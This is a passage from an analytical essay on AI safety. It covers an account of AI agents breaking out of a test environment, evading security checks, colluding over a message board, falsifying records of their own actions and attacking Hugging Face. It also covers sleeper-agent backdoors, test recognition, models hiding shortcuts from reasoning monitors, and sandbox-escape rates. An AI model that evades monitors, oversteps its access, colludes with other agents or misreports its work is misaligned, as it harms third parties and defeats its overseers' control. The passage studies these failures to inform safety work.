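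The character-trained models also made more excuses. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they wrote in their reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The model without character training did this before 34% of its harmful answers.

Character training didn't stop the models from learning to cheat at programming either. But even after they had learned to, they cheated less than the original model on written tasks unrelated to code. The good behaviour lasted best where the new training didn't directly reward the opposite. The experiment put one small model under deliberate pressure, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones. The pressure is realistic, though, because any developer that accidentally rewards cheating applies some of it.

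Other experiments give more reason for optimism. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), rewarding wrong answers made models misaligned in many subjects, but models with safety training changed less than models trained only to be helpful. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes tasks that a model could finish honestly, but where it could get more reward by ignoring limits on what it was allowed to do. Models often learned to break the limits, even when such tasks were a minority of the training, and did the same on new tasks. But training models to respect the limits also carried over, including to new wording and to cases where the user had since given wider permission.

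Both good and bad behaviour can therefore generalize to new situations. Developers have difficulty knowing which they have taught, and whether their tests cover the situations in which the two would look different.

### A model that didn't give up

OpenAI's experience with a model built for long tasks shows how this works outside an experiment. Early in the model's internal use, staff told it to post its results only to an internal chat channel. The public benchmark it was working on had instructions to post results on a public website, so the model followed those instead and spent about an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access. According to OpenAI, earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked it, the model found a way round, and it openly described what it was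 doing.

The earlier models thus had a clean record at least partly because they couldn't get past the restrictions. A test that counted only successful escapes would have scored that inability as good behaviour.

Besides writing new tests based on these failures, OpenAI made several changes before restoring access. It found that the model was worse at remembering its instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to remember them better. It added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user. OpenAI also let users see more of what the model was doing.

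OpenAI then replayed some of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, though OpenAI gave no figures. It judged the missed actions to be minor. In one of them, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' computers for no good reason. The replay is decent evidence that the changes work against failures OpenAI already knew about, but weaker evidence that they would work against new kinds of failure.

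When OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, it said it had seen no serious breach of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. The same day, its investigators linked a break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI's models.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The break-in began during a test of how well several models could attack software. To see the models' full abilities, OpenAI (2026) had made them less likely to refuse such work and had left off the filters that protect its public products. It believed the test was isolated from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public.

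The test had 898 tasks, and before the incident OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave messages for one another, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. The groups identified 1,200 agents on the message board and 70,000 messages, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

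OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce answers, and were mostly trying to convince the automated scorer that they had found them honestly. The agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked, and they altered records of their own actions. None of this could have helped them, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had found the answers.

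The behaviour came partly from training. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems and look for hidden files had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and some of these attempts had earned rewards. OpenAI also trains some agents to cooperate on shared tasks, and it believes the unauthorized messages started when agents carried that cooperation over to a setting where OpenAI didn't want it.

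This partly resembles the Anthropic experiment, in which a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks behaved worse elsewhere. But OpenAI's agents didn't become malicious in general. Some refused to take part, and one called the attack clearly unethical. Another noted that it shouldn't harm real systems, then went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO". Testing agents individually would have missed this kind of influence.

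OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems on this test. With ChatGPT's software and instructions, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. This is good for ChatGPT's users, but it also means that a model's behaviour as a product may be a very poor guide to its behaviour in a laboratory, where a company will usually run its most capable models first.

OpenAI noticed the breach only on 19 July, about a week after it happened, although one team had seen some of the warning signs in late May. The company says its monitors of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if they had been running on this test, though such monitoring is becoming less reliable.

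In Carlsmith's terms, OpenAI thought it was testing its models on a safe input. The input probably would have been safe for weaker models, but these models were capable enough to make it dangerous.

### Pachocki, Khlaaf and Hobbhahn

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "The fundamental challenge of AI alignment is generalization." One of his examples is the attack, in which he says the agents kept to a trained limit against manipulating people but broke other limits, against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings. An exchange that OpenAI published fits this account. One agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and the reply on the message board was not to do so without explicit consent. Training may explain that reply, but ordinary caution might too, since an email could have alerted somebody.

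Pachocki sees weaknesses in both of the main ways to train good behaviour. Rewarding a model for following written principles works well on average, but depends on which situations the training covered. Giving it good attitudes through the texts it learns from may not withstand later training on very hard goals, because the model can learn to rationalize what it is doing as consistent with those attitudes. Khursheed and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their small model. Pachocki says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalization for predicting how such models will act.

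Khlaaf, who once did contract safety work for OpenAI, treats the attack as an ordinary failure of testing and containment. According to ndurner's *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, Khlaaf objects that phrases like "loss of control" imply the machine has agency when it doesn't. On this account, OpenAI created a bad incentive, left a network connection in a supposedly isolated environment and didn't watch the test.

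Several people interviewed for Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* partly agree. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, says the system was given a task and cheated. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, calls the test normal but thinks OpenAI should have physically separated it from the outside world. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, accepts the word "rogue" if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it implies that the model had developed malicious goals. He doesn't think the system simply did as it was told, because hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task.

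These accounts are largely compatible, since Khlaaf's explains why the agents were able to reach Hugging Face and Pachocki's explains why they tried. Proper isolation would have stopped the agents without improving their behaviour, and better-behaved agents wouldn't have attacked even with an open connection. Each account also suits its author to some extent. Describing an unsolved scientific problem is more comfortable for OpenAI's chief scientist than describing a badly supervised test, and Khlaaf has long argued that AI companies neglect ordinary safety engineering.

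The difference matters more for later systems. If containment is the main problem, engineers already know a lot about how to fix it. But OpenAI had tested and approved this environment, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. Containment will have to keep improving as fast as the models do, unless the models become less inclined to escape. We can't tell from this incident how well normal training would have held, because OpenAI had deliberately weakened part of that training.

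Some commentators were reassured by what the agents wanted. ndurner repeats a distinction between "means-misaligned" systems, which pursue the goal they were given by forbidden methods, and "ends-misaligned" systems, which pursue a different goal. In July, ndurner put the agents in the first category and saw no sign that they sought resources to help them pursue other goals. OpenAI's August report makes that harder to accept, because some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering access and passwords that might be useful to the group. They still seem to have been doing this to get a test score, which is reassuring about their motives but leaves open how much damage they might do to get it.

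Anthropic had three similar incidents, and ndurner's account of them fits Khlaaf's reading better. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in an exercise without internet access, but a partner company had connected it. Claude therefore attacked real organizations, mistaking them for part of the exercise. However, Khursheed and colleagues cite a case in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets, arguing that they were simulated, so a false description may not fully explain such attacks.

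### What the definitions make of the attack

How serious the attack was depends a good deal on what "safety" means.

| Definition | What matters | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-constraint view, judged by harm done | Damage to users and other people | Minor incident |
| Harm-constraint view, Leveson's version | Whether the controls kept the system within its limits | Serious failure |
| Safety Conception | Whether research aims to reduce harm from AI | Research on preventing a repeat is AI safety |
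| Catastrophic Conception | What it implies about stronger systems | Warning of a possible catastrophe |

Hugging Face reported that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal data. Someone who judges incidents by total damage would rank this one far below a single death. Leveson's version of the view is stricter because it counts the several limits that the agents broke and that were supposed to hold, whatever the damage. In Habli's terms, this was a safety incident for OpenAI because nobody there intended harm, though Hugging Face had good reason to treat it as a security event.

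The Safety Conception defines a field of research, so it doesn't rate how serious incidents are. It covers work to improve isolation, training and monitoring equally, so under this definition Khlaaf and Pachocki disagree about priorities within AI safety. People who hold the Catastrophic Conception can point out that OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot".

OpenAI says that the attack didn't affect customer data or how its products worked. ChatGPT's record of harm to its users would therefore be the same if the attack had never happened. This is a problem for anyone who uses a product's record as evidence about a company's most capable systems.

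## Whether the methods used on present harms work on more capable systems

ChatGPT's record with its users contained no sign of the coming attack on Hugging Face. But even if a product's record is a poor guide to how a stronger model will behave, the company could still have the right tools for training and checking that model.

### Casper's case for shared methods

The AI researcher Stephen Casper defended the tools in reply to Christiano's argument that alignment is distinct from its near-term applications. Casper thinks people who worry about extinction should also value work on present problems, because present harm matters for its own sake and the work teaches useful lessons and wins allies among people who study those harms.

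Casper finds it "incredibly hard to imagine" making present AI go very well without developing tools and policies that would help with more dangerous systems. Engineers building safe self-driving cars, for example, need reliable ways to detect and handle unusual situations. A good recommender system, the software that picks your next video, has to infer what people actually want rather than what they seem to want. Laws on AI weapons or discriminatory software would set precedents, and the bureaucracy around them might delay the release of risky systems.

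Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, agreed that present harm matters for its own sake but thought that emphasizing this could mislead, because people choosing what to work on still have to weigh how important, solvable and neglected each problem is. This is hard to judge when a problem is politically charged. Nanda thought the best present problems to work on were in widely used products whose makers had little commercial reason to fix them. Casper mostly conceded that without the lessons and allies it brings, this work would be very worthy but probably not a top priority. Casper's case therefore depends a good deal on whether the lessons carry over to more capable systems.

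Christiano agreed with most of the post but expected little overlap with his own research, which was mainly about two problems. A capable AI might understand the world very differently from people, and tell them what a person would say instead of what is true. Or it might realize that people are testing it and behave differently once it believes it is free. Neither problem is likely to be serious for a self-driving car, partly because engineers can check whether there really was a pedestrian in the road.

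Casper replied that any misaligned model does bad things on some inputs, so a tool for finding those inputs should help with self-driving cars too. Another reader suggested a counterexample, a tool that detects whether a model is telling people what it believes. A bad self-driving car isn't secretly able to drive well, so the tool would find nothing. Casper thought the technique behind the tool could have other uses, but accepted that improving a technique in general is different from tuning it for one application.

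Methods used on present harms often work on more capable systems too, but people can only test them on the failures that present systems have. Each method also depends on some assumption about the system, and it may stop working when that assumption fails, even if it worked well before.

### Ratings from people who can't judge the answer

Developers have used human ratings to train chatbots to be polite, to refuse dangerous requests and to respond better to people in distress. The method depends on raters being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Almost anybody can recognize a rude reply, but even OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed about replies to people in crisis. A rater with ten minutes may have little idea whether a long computer program or a new proof is good.

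Random mistakes by raters make training slower, but systematic ones can reverse it. Suppose a model gives a correct answer and a wrong but persuasive one. If raters prefer the correct answer with probability *P*, the reward model learns to score it higher by

$$r_{\text{correct}} - r_{\text{wrong}} = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

If 80% of raters recognize that the wrong answer is wrong, the correct answer scores about 1.4 points higher. If only 40% do, the correct answer scores 0.4 points lower, and training pushes the model towards answers that are wrong but persuasive. Collecting more ratings from the same people would measure their mistaken preference more precisely without correcting it.

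Something like this can happen with ordinary models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on human ratings and then asked people with limited time to check the answers. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming.

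Scalable oversight is research on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. One approach has an AI point out flaws that a rater would miss. Another is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. Both approaches rely on work being easier to check than to do. This is often true, as with a completed sudoku, but finding a flaw that a clever programmer has deliberately hidden may be harder than writing the program.

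*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimates how well weaker models can supervise stronger ones. It treats supervision as a contest and gives each side an Elo rating, as in chess, where a player 400 points behind can expect to score about one point in every 11 games. Using results from games between models of different strengths, the paper calculates how often a chain of supervision would succeed, with trusted models checking somewhat stronger ones, which then check the next level. With a total gap of 400 points, the calculated success rate was 52% in debate but 10% when the task was to find flaws planted in code. The rates were lower still for stronger systems.

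Those figures come from simple games and fitted curves, so I wouldn't read much into the exact percentages.

 They do show why small steps aren't a complete answer, because every link in the chain has to work.

### Adversarial testing of a model that recognizes tests

In adversarial testing, people or programs try to make a model misbehave, and the developer trains it on the failures they find. This works well for present harms, because a user who wants to trick a chatbot will probably try much the same things as a hired tester. The method relies on testers being able to reproduce the situations in which the model would fail, and on the model behaving the same way in tests as in actual use.

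In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues violated this assumption by training a model to turn hostile only when a prompt contained a certain marker. Testers who didn't know the marker found other prompts that produced hostility, and the researchers trained those responses away. The model still turned hostile when the marker was present, so the training had mostly made it more selective about when to be hostile. The researchers planted this fault on purpose, but ordinary-looking training data can produce something similar, as it did in the GPT-4o models that misbehaved only inside a Python template.

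Recognizing a test is itself an ability, so this problem may grow as models improve. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations but recognizes 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will measure a rate of 0.5%. If the next model misbehaves just as often in real use but recognizes 99% of tests, they will measure 0.05% and may think it is ten times safer.

Developers now check whether models recognize that they are being tested or deliberately underperform. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on both in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Stronger models can also help with testing, so testing may partly keep up as systems become more capable. A failure that testers find is still real, whether or not the model thought it was being tested.

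### Reading a model's internal workings

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a network as it runs. A simple tool is a probe, which takes a list of those numbers, *h*, and estimates the probability that something is present, such as a request for help with a weapon:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Researchers fit the probe's weights *w* and bias *b* to labelled examples. A developer can then run the probe on every conversation with little extra computation, which makes it useful against present misuse.

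The method depends on researchers labeling the examples correctly. They can do this for weapons requests, but a lie detector needs examples in which people know whether the model is lying. On subjects that people can't check, the labels would reflect what people believe, and the probe might learn to detect those beliefs instead of the truth. This is Christiano's worry about an AI that says what a person would say.

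The tool mentioned in the exchange with Casper tries to avoid labels. It searches for a signal that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, as their probabilities of being true should. But the opinions of a consistent, mistaken person would also meet this condition.

The best evidence that audits can work comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). The researchers trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models, for example by putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams tried to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using interpretability, searches of the training data and ordinary questioning. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. The three successes are encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, and the model was no more capable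 than they were.

Pachocki compares interpretability research to neuroscience, which can explain small mechanisms but can't fully describe the behaviour of the whole brain. Interpretability still has one lasting advantage, which is that a model has to use its network even if it doesn't need to write down its reasoning.

### Monitoring what a model writes before it acts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. As AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains, developers often have one leading model review another's actions and reasoning, so that they can stop an agent before it does damage. (AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

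In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, on programming tasks (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). This could catch cheating far more effectively than checking only actions and results. The result is more hopeful about weak supervisors than the one from Engels and colleagues. The stronger model often wrote down what it was doing, so GPT-4o didn't have to outwit it.

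The method assumes that a model has to write down the reasoning that matters, and that it doesn't shape the text to mislead whoever reads it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper with contributors from several competing companies, called the opportunity "new and fragile". In March 2026 OpenAI still found models' reasoning generally easy to monitor. By September Pachocki was writing that the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing", and gave three causes:

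- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise, so it is harder to leave the reasoning itself alone.
- They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- They can do more without writing any reasoning at all.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported AISI's tests in December and found that some properties that monitoring depends on were weakening faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing any working, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out particular content when told to, though they struggled to keep this up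 over tens of thousands of words.

AISI also had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

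The decline seems to follow partly from making models better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text more accurately after their initial training can do more without written reasoning, and that some design changes have the same effect. Further training with rewards can give models more control over what they write. OpenAI expects monitoring to get harder as models scale up. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects evidence for the same link and mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a "looped" model, one that passes its calculations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before it writes a word.

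A change like that can make a safety method obsolete even if no one finds a way around it. In the 1890s, cities had good reason to get better at removing horse manure, but that skill became much less useful once cars replaced horses.

The trend isn't perfectly steady, though. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) points out that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its written reasoning better than any current model, which nobody knew when it came out because the test didn't exist yet. Developers may also be able to reverse some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. It made monitoring easier in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less revealing. The reward doesn't involve a monitor, so the model isn't learning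 to get past one. It isn't yet known whether this works on the largest models, which can do the most without writing anything.

### Removing the sign of a fault

Google's report gives an example of how monitoring can go wrong. In a small training run, separate from any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage Cheng quotes, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

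These figures measure slightly different things, so the following calculation is rough. If the model had taken 100 shortcuts at the start and 26% more at the end, the number of silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, but someone who only counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement.

A penalty on the reasoning leaves a model with two ways to avoid it, and the easier one may be to stop mentioning the shortcut. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.3 points on average, a shortcut earns 1 point, and mentioning the shortcut costs 0.6:

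| Behaviour | Points |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.3 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 |

A larger penalty would make honesty more rewarding than an open shortcut, but the silent shortcut would still get the highest reward. To remove the fault, the developer has to stop rewarding the shortcut itself, for instance by fixing the test that the model exploits. Baker and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained a model against a monitor of its reasoning. Under too much of this pressure, the model kept cheating and hid its intentions.

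The difference between fixing a cause and removing its visible sign matters less when the sign is itself the harm. If a chatbot stops insulting people, the people it would have insulted are better off, regardless of what happens inside the network. But when the sign is only a symptom, removing it also removes the evidence developers need to find the cause.

### Safety tests that measure ability

Developers judge all these methods by tests, and some "safety" tests mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked this for a wide range of them. They took the scores of dozens of models on ordinary ability tests, in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, and combined them into one capability score. The weights came from principal component analysis, which finds the combination that captures as much as possible of the variation between models.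 They then compared how each safety test and the capability score ranked the models. For *n* models without ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both, except that the last two swap places, the correlation is 0.9.

Scores on tests of whether models could identify common misconceptions as false, or recognize the right answer to a moral question, correlated strongly with capability, while scores for social bias and resistance to users' tricks mostly didn't. More capable models were less safe on tests of knowledge useful for weapons. To counter safetywashing, Ren and colleagues wanted safety researchers to concentrate on properties that don't improve automatically with scale.

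The harm still matters even if the correlation is strong. A patient benefits from correct medical advice even if the advice is correct only because the model is bigger. The correlation also describes only the models that Ren and colleagues tested, and it might not hold for much stronger ones.

Later work separated some properties that older tests had mixed together. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren and colleagues first asked models neutral questions to find out what they believed, then pressured them to say something else. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but weren't more honest about them, and a test that only counted true answers would not have shown this. AISI's results on written reasoning are closer to the pattern for weapons knowledge, since the models that could do the most without writing out their reasoning were harder to monitor.

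If a company's new chatbot gives fewer harmful answers than its last one, the improvement may come from safety training or from greater ability. Before crediting the training, the company would have to compare the chatbot with an equally capable model that hadn't had that training.

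## Whether work on present harms helps or hinders work on catastrophe

Even if a method that makes chatbots safer fails on much stronger systems, work on present harms could affect the risk of catastrophe by changing what people do. It can produce laws, agencies and alliances that are useful later. It can also compete with work on catastrophe for money and attention, help companies sell AI and build the next system sooner, or lead regulators to believe they have nothing to worry about.

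### Laws and collaborations that might last

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call it a mistake to treat present and long-term problems as disconnected. They think people who worry about the long term should care about present problems, because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could significantly affect what happens later. They also think people who work on present problems could use the forecasts and contingency plans of those who focus on the long term.

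This explains how the two kinds of work might be connected, but not how strongly. An agency set up to check hiring software for bias might have the power to demand documents from AI companies, which would help against almost any danger, but it might also have no staff who understand cyberattacks.

The law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that present harms and catastrophic risks each strengthen the case for regulation. Once a law on present harms exists, legislators can amend it to deal with new dangers instead of starting from nothing. Mandatory adversarial testing would catch insulting answers and also show how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations and how much dangerous information it contains. If companies have to pay for the harm their products do, they may test later products more carefully.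 Fear of catastrophe could, in turn, bring money and votes for regulation from people who don't normally care about discrimination or privacy.

The argument works best for general powers, such as the power to inspect a model before its release. It works less well for detailed rules, because testers who are good at getting a model to produce insults may know nothing about viruses. California's experience supports only part of the argument. The state has laws on both companion chatbots and catastrophic risk, so neither subject crowded out the other, but legislators wrote the laws separately and didn't extend either to cover the other's subject.

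There seems to be no clear example yet of an institution or rule made for the present harms of AI and later used against catastrophic ones. The nearest thing is a proposal from a meeting in Athens, where participants discussed how to prevent and prepare for serious AI incidents, building on the OECD's work on monitoring and reporting incidents (The Future Society, 2026). Incident reporting is a good candidate for this kind of reuse because a register of harms could start to include near misses without much redesign.

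### Assessing a risk and objecting to talk about it

In 2023, prominent researchers and company leaders signed public statements about the risk of extinction, and many people in AI ethics were outraged. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, think the two sides could learn from ordinary risk management. They imagine a chemical company where one executive warns about spills and another warns that the business model has no future, and they say competent managers would plan for both.

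They sketch a risk matrix, which sorts risks by likelihood and impact. They tentatively place extinction under low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination under very high likelihood and lower impact. An organization can then treat a risk, tolerate it, transfer it to somebody else (usually an insurer) or end the activity that causes it. So a person can accept that the risk of extinction is real and still decide to tolerate it for now.

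A better matrix wouldn't satisfy many critics, because they object to the discussion itself. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called one of the statements "openly regulatory interference", and the linguist Emily Bender said that people who worry about extinction are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Sætra and Danaher want people to separate these political objections from the assessment of each risk. For example, someone could think extinction fairly likely and still suspect that a company raises the subject to avoid rules on its products.

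Part of the political dispute is about facts. If regulators have little attention to give, talk of extinction may draw it away from discrimination, and researchers can try to find out how scarce that attention is. The two sides could also cooperate without settling the dispute. In *Bridging the gap*, Stix and Maas propose an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal term for an agreement on what to do between people who disagree about why. One person might support audits of AI systems because they could find racial bias, and another because they could find hidden goals. The two would probably disagree again when deciding what the auditors should look for first.

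### Whether one worry crowds out another

The best evidence on distraction comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 participants and Study 3 had 4,800, all from the United States. Study 2 had 1,500 from the United States and 1,500 from Britain.

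Some participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

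The table shows how much the headlines about extinction changed the ratings. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
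| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If talk of extinction distracted people, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger Study 3 didn't reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would have looked significant by chance even if none were true. People in all groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

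This is decent evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, in which a reader who hears about extinction stops caring about bias. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and treats the experiments as showing that the claim is false. But participants could give every danger in the table a 10, whereas a minister with one free hour or a foundation with one grant has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise, regulators' attention and the agendas of institutions. The experiments also tested one short exposure, not years of news coverage.

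Hoes and Gilardi's regressions test the effect of talk about extinction, not whether work on present harms draws attention away from catastrophe. A little evidence bears on that second question. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that public concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They think messages about extinction haven't produced a lasting movement because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't picture themselves in the story. If so, messages about present harms may bring in supporters whom messages about extinction never would. It's less clear that a voter worried about losing a job would go on to support rules about biological weapons.

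In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2018) saw little conflict between the two kinds of work over money or talent. She argued that donors who cared about advanced AI wouldn't otherwise have paid for work on present problems, so the funding was "more like two growing pies", and that different people were drawn to each subject. She did see competition for media attention, but she thought most articles about superintelligence were so bad that she would have been happy for journalists to write about today's systems instead.

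That was eight years ago, and governments don't work like private donors. Britain, for example, decided to stop its AI institute from working on bias. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch, which works on present harms, takes long-term risks seriously but argues that outsized attention to superintelligence undermines the governance of models that already need it.

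Krakovna called people who care about present and future systems "natural allies", the opposite of Bender's view. The Future of Life Institute, which republished Krakovna's essay, has since acted on that idea despite its focus on large-scale risks. In March 2026 Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with the institute on harm from AI companions. They planned a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm. This is the sort of collaboration Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had in mind, though it is too early to know whether it will make Florida's government more interested in extinction risk.

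### How often the two groups work together

Alliances are easier between people who know each other, but safety and ethics researchers mostly don't write papers together. Roytburg and Miller found that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. Only 9.5% of the papers used terms from both fields.

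They also counted steps between people, where two co-authors are one step apart. Of the possible pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were within five steps of each other. That is moderately lower than the 21.5% expected if the labels in the same network were assigned at random.

Roytburg and Miller worry that the links between safety and ethics researchers depend on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups. But the figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were randomly shuffled. Most of this dependence therefore comes from a few people co-authoring papers with a great many others, and would exist without any split between safety and ethics.

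Their suggestions include joint conferences and shared tests, such as one that requires a model both to resist users' attempts to trick it and to treat different groups fairly. These might help, but researchers don't need to have written a paper together to support the same law.

### The climber and the chalk

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) make the most radical argument that safety work can do harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk four feet above the ground. Giving the climber chalk would be wrong, because it would allow a higher climb without preventing the fall, turning a few broken bones into a likely death.

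They think some AI safety measures are like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI will certainly have a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the power we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
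4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

Delaying a failure could make it worse. Suppose, for example, that AI passes through three levels of power and fails once, after which people stop developing it. The failure kills 10,000 people if it happens at level 1, 1 million at level 2 and 100 million at level 3.

| | Fails at level 1 | Fails at level 2 | Fails at level 3 | Expected deaths |
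|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safety measure | 70% | 25% | 5% | 5.3 million |
| With the safety measure | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40.4 million |

The measure prevents most of the early failures, as its designers intended, and makes the expected death toll almost eight times as high.

The philosophers apply this argument only to some safety measures. Sterilizing surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous later, and locking a door doesn't make burglars more capable. By the same reasoning, correcting a biased hiring tool doesn't make later AI more dangerous. Teaching a chatbot to respond better to people in crisis would do so only if it helped AI become more powerful before the first big failure.

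### The three replies

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider three kinds of reply, which they call optimism, holism and mitigation.

Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than danger grows, so the big failure may never come. The philosophers answer that safety measures always depend on something fallible, such as a regulator, a programmer or a switch, which limits how reliable they can get. Near-perfect safety also requires a precision that causing damage does not. AI could help with safety, but it could also help to cause harm. Even if these effects balance on average, one period in which danger outpaces safety may be enough to cause the big failure.

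Whether failure eventually becomes almost certain depends on whether the yearly risk can keep falling towards zero quickly enough. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk over all future time is only about 2%. If the yearly risk can never fall below 0.1%, the chance of avoiding failure for 1,000 years is at most about 37%, and keeps shrinking after that. The philosophers give good reasons to expect some lower limit. But if that limit is low enough, failure could remain unlikely for centuries, unlike in the climber's case.

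Holists say it is a mistake to look only at the first failure. The philosophers discuss three versions:

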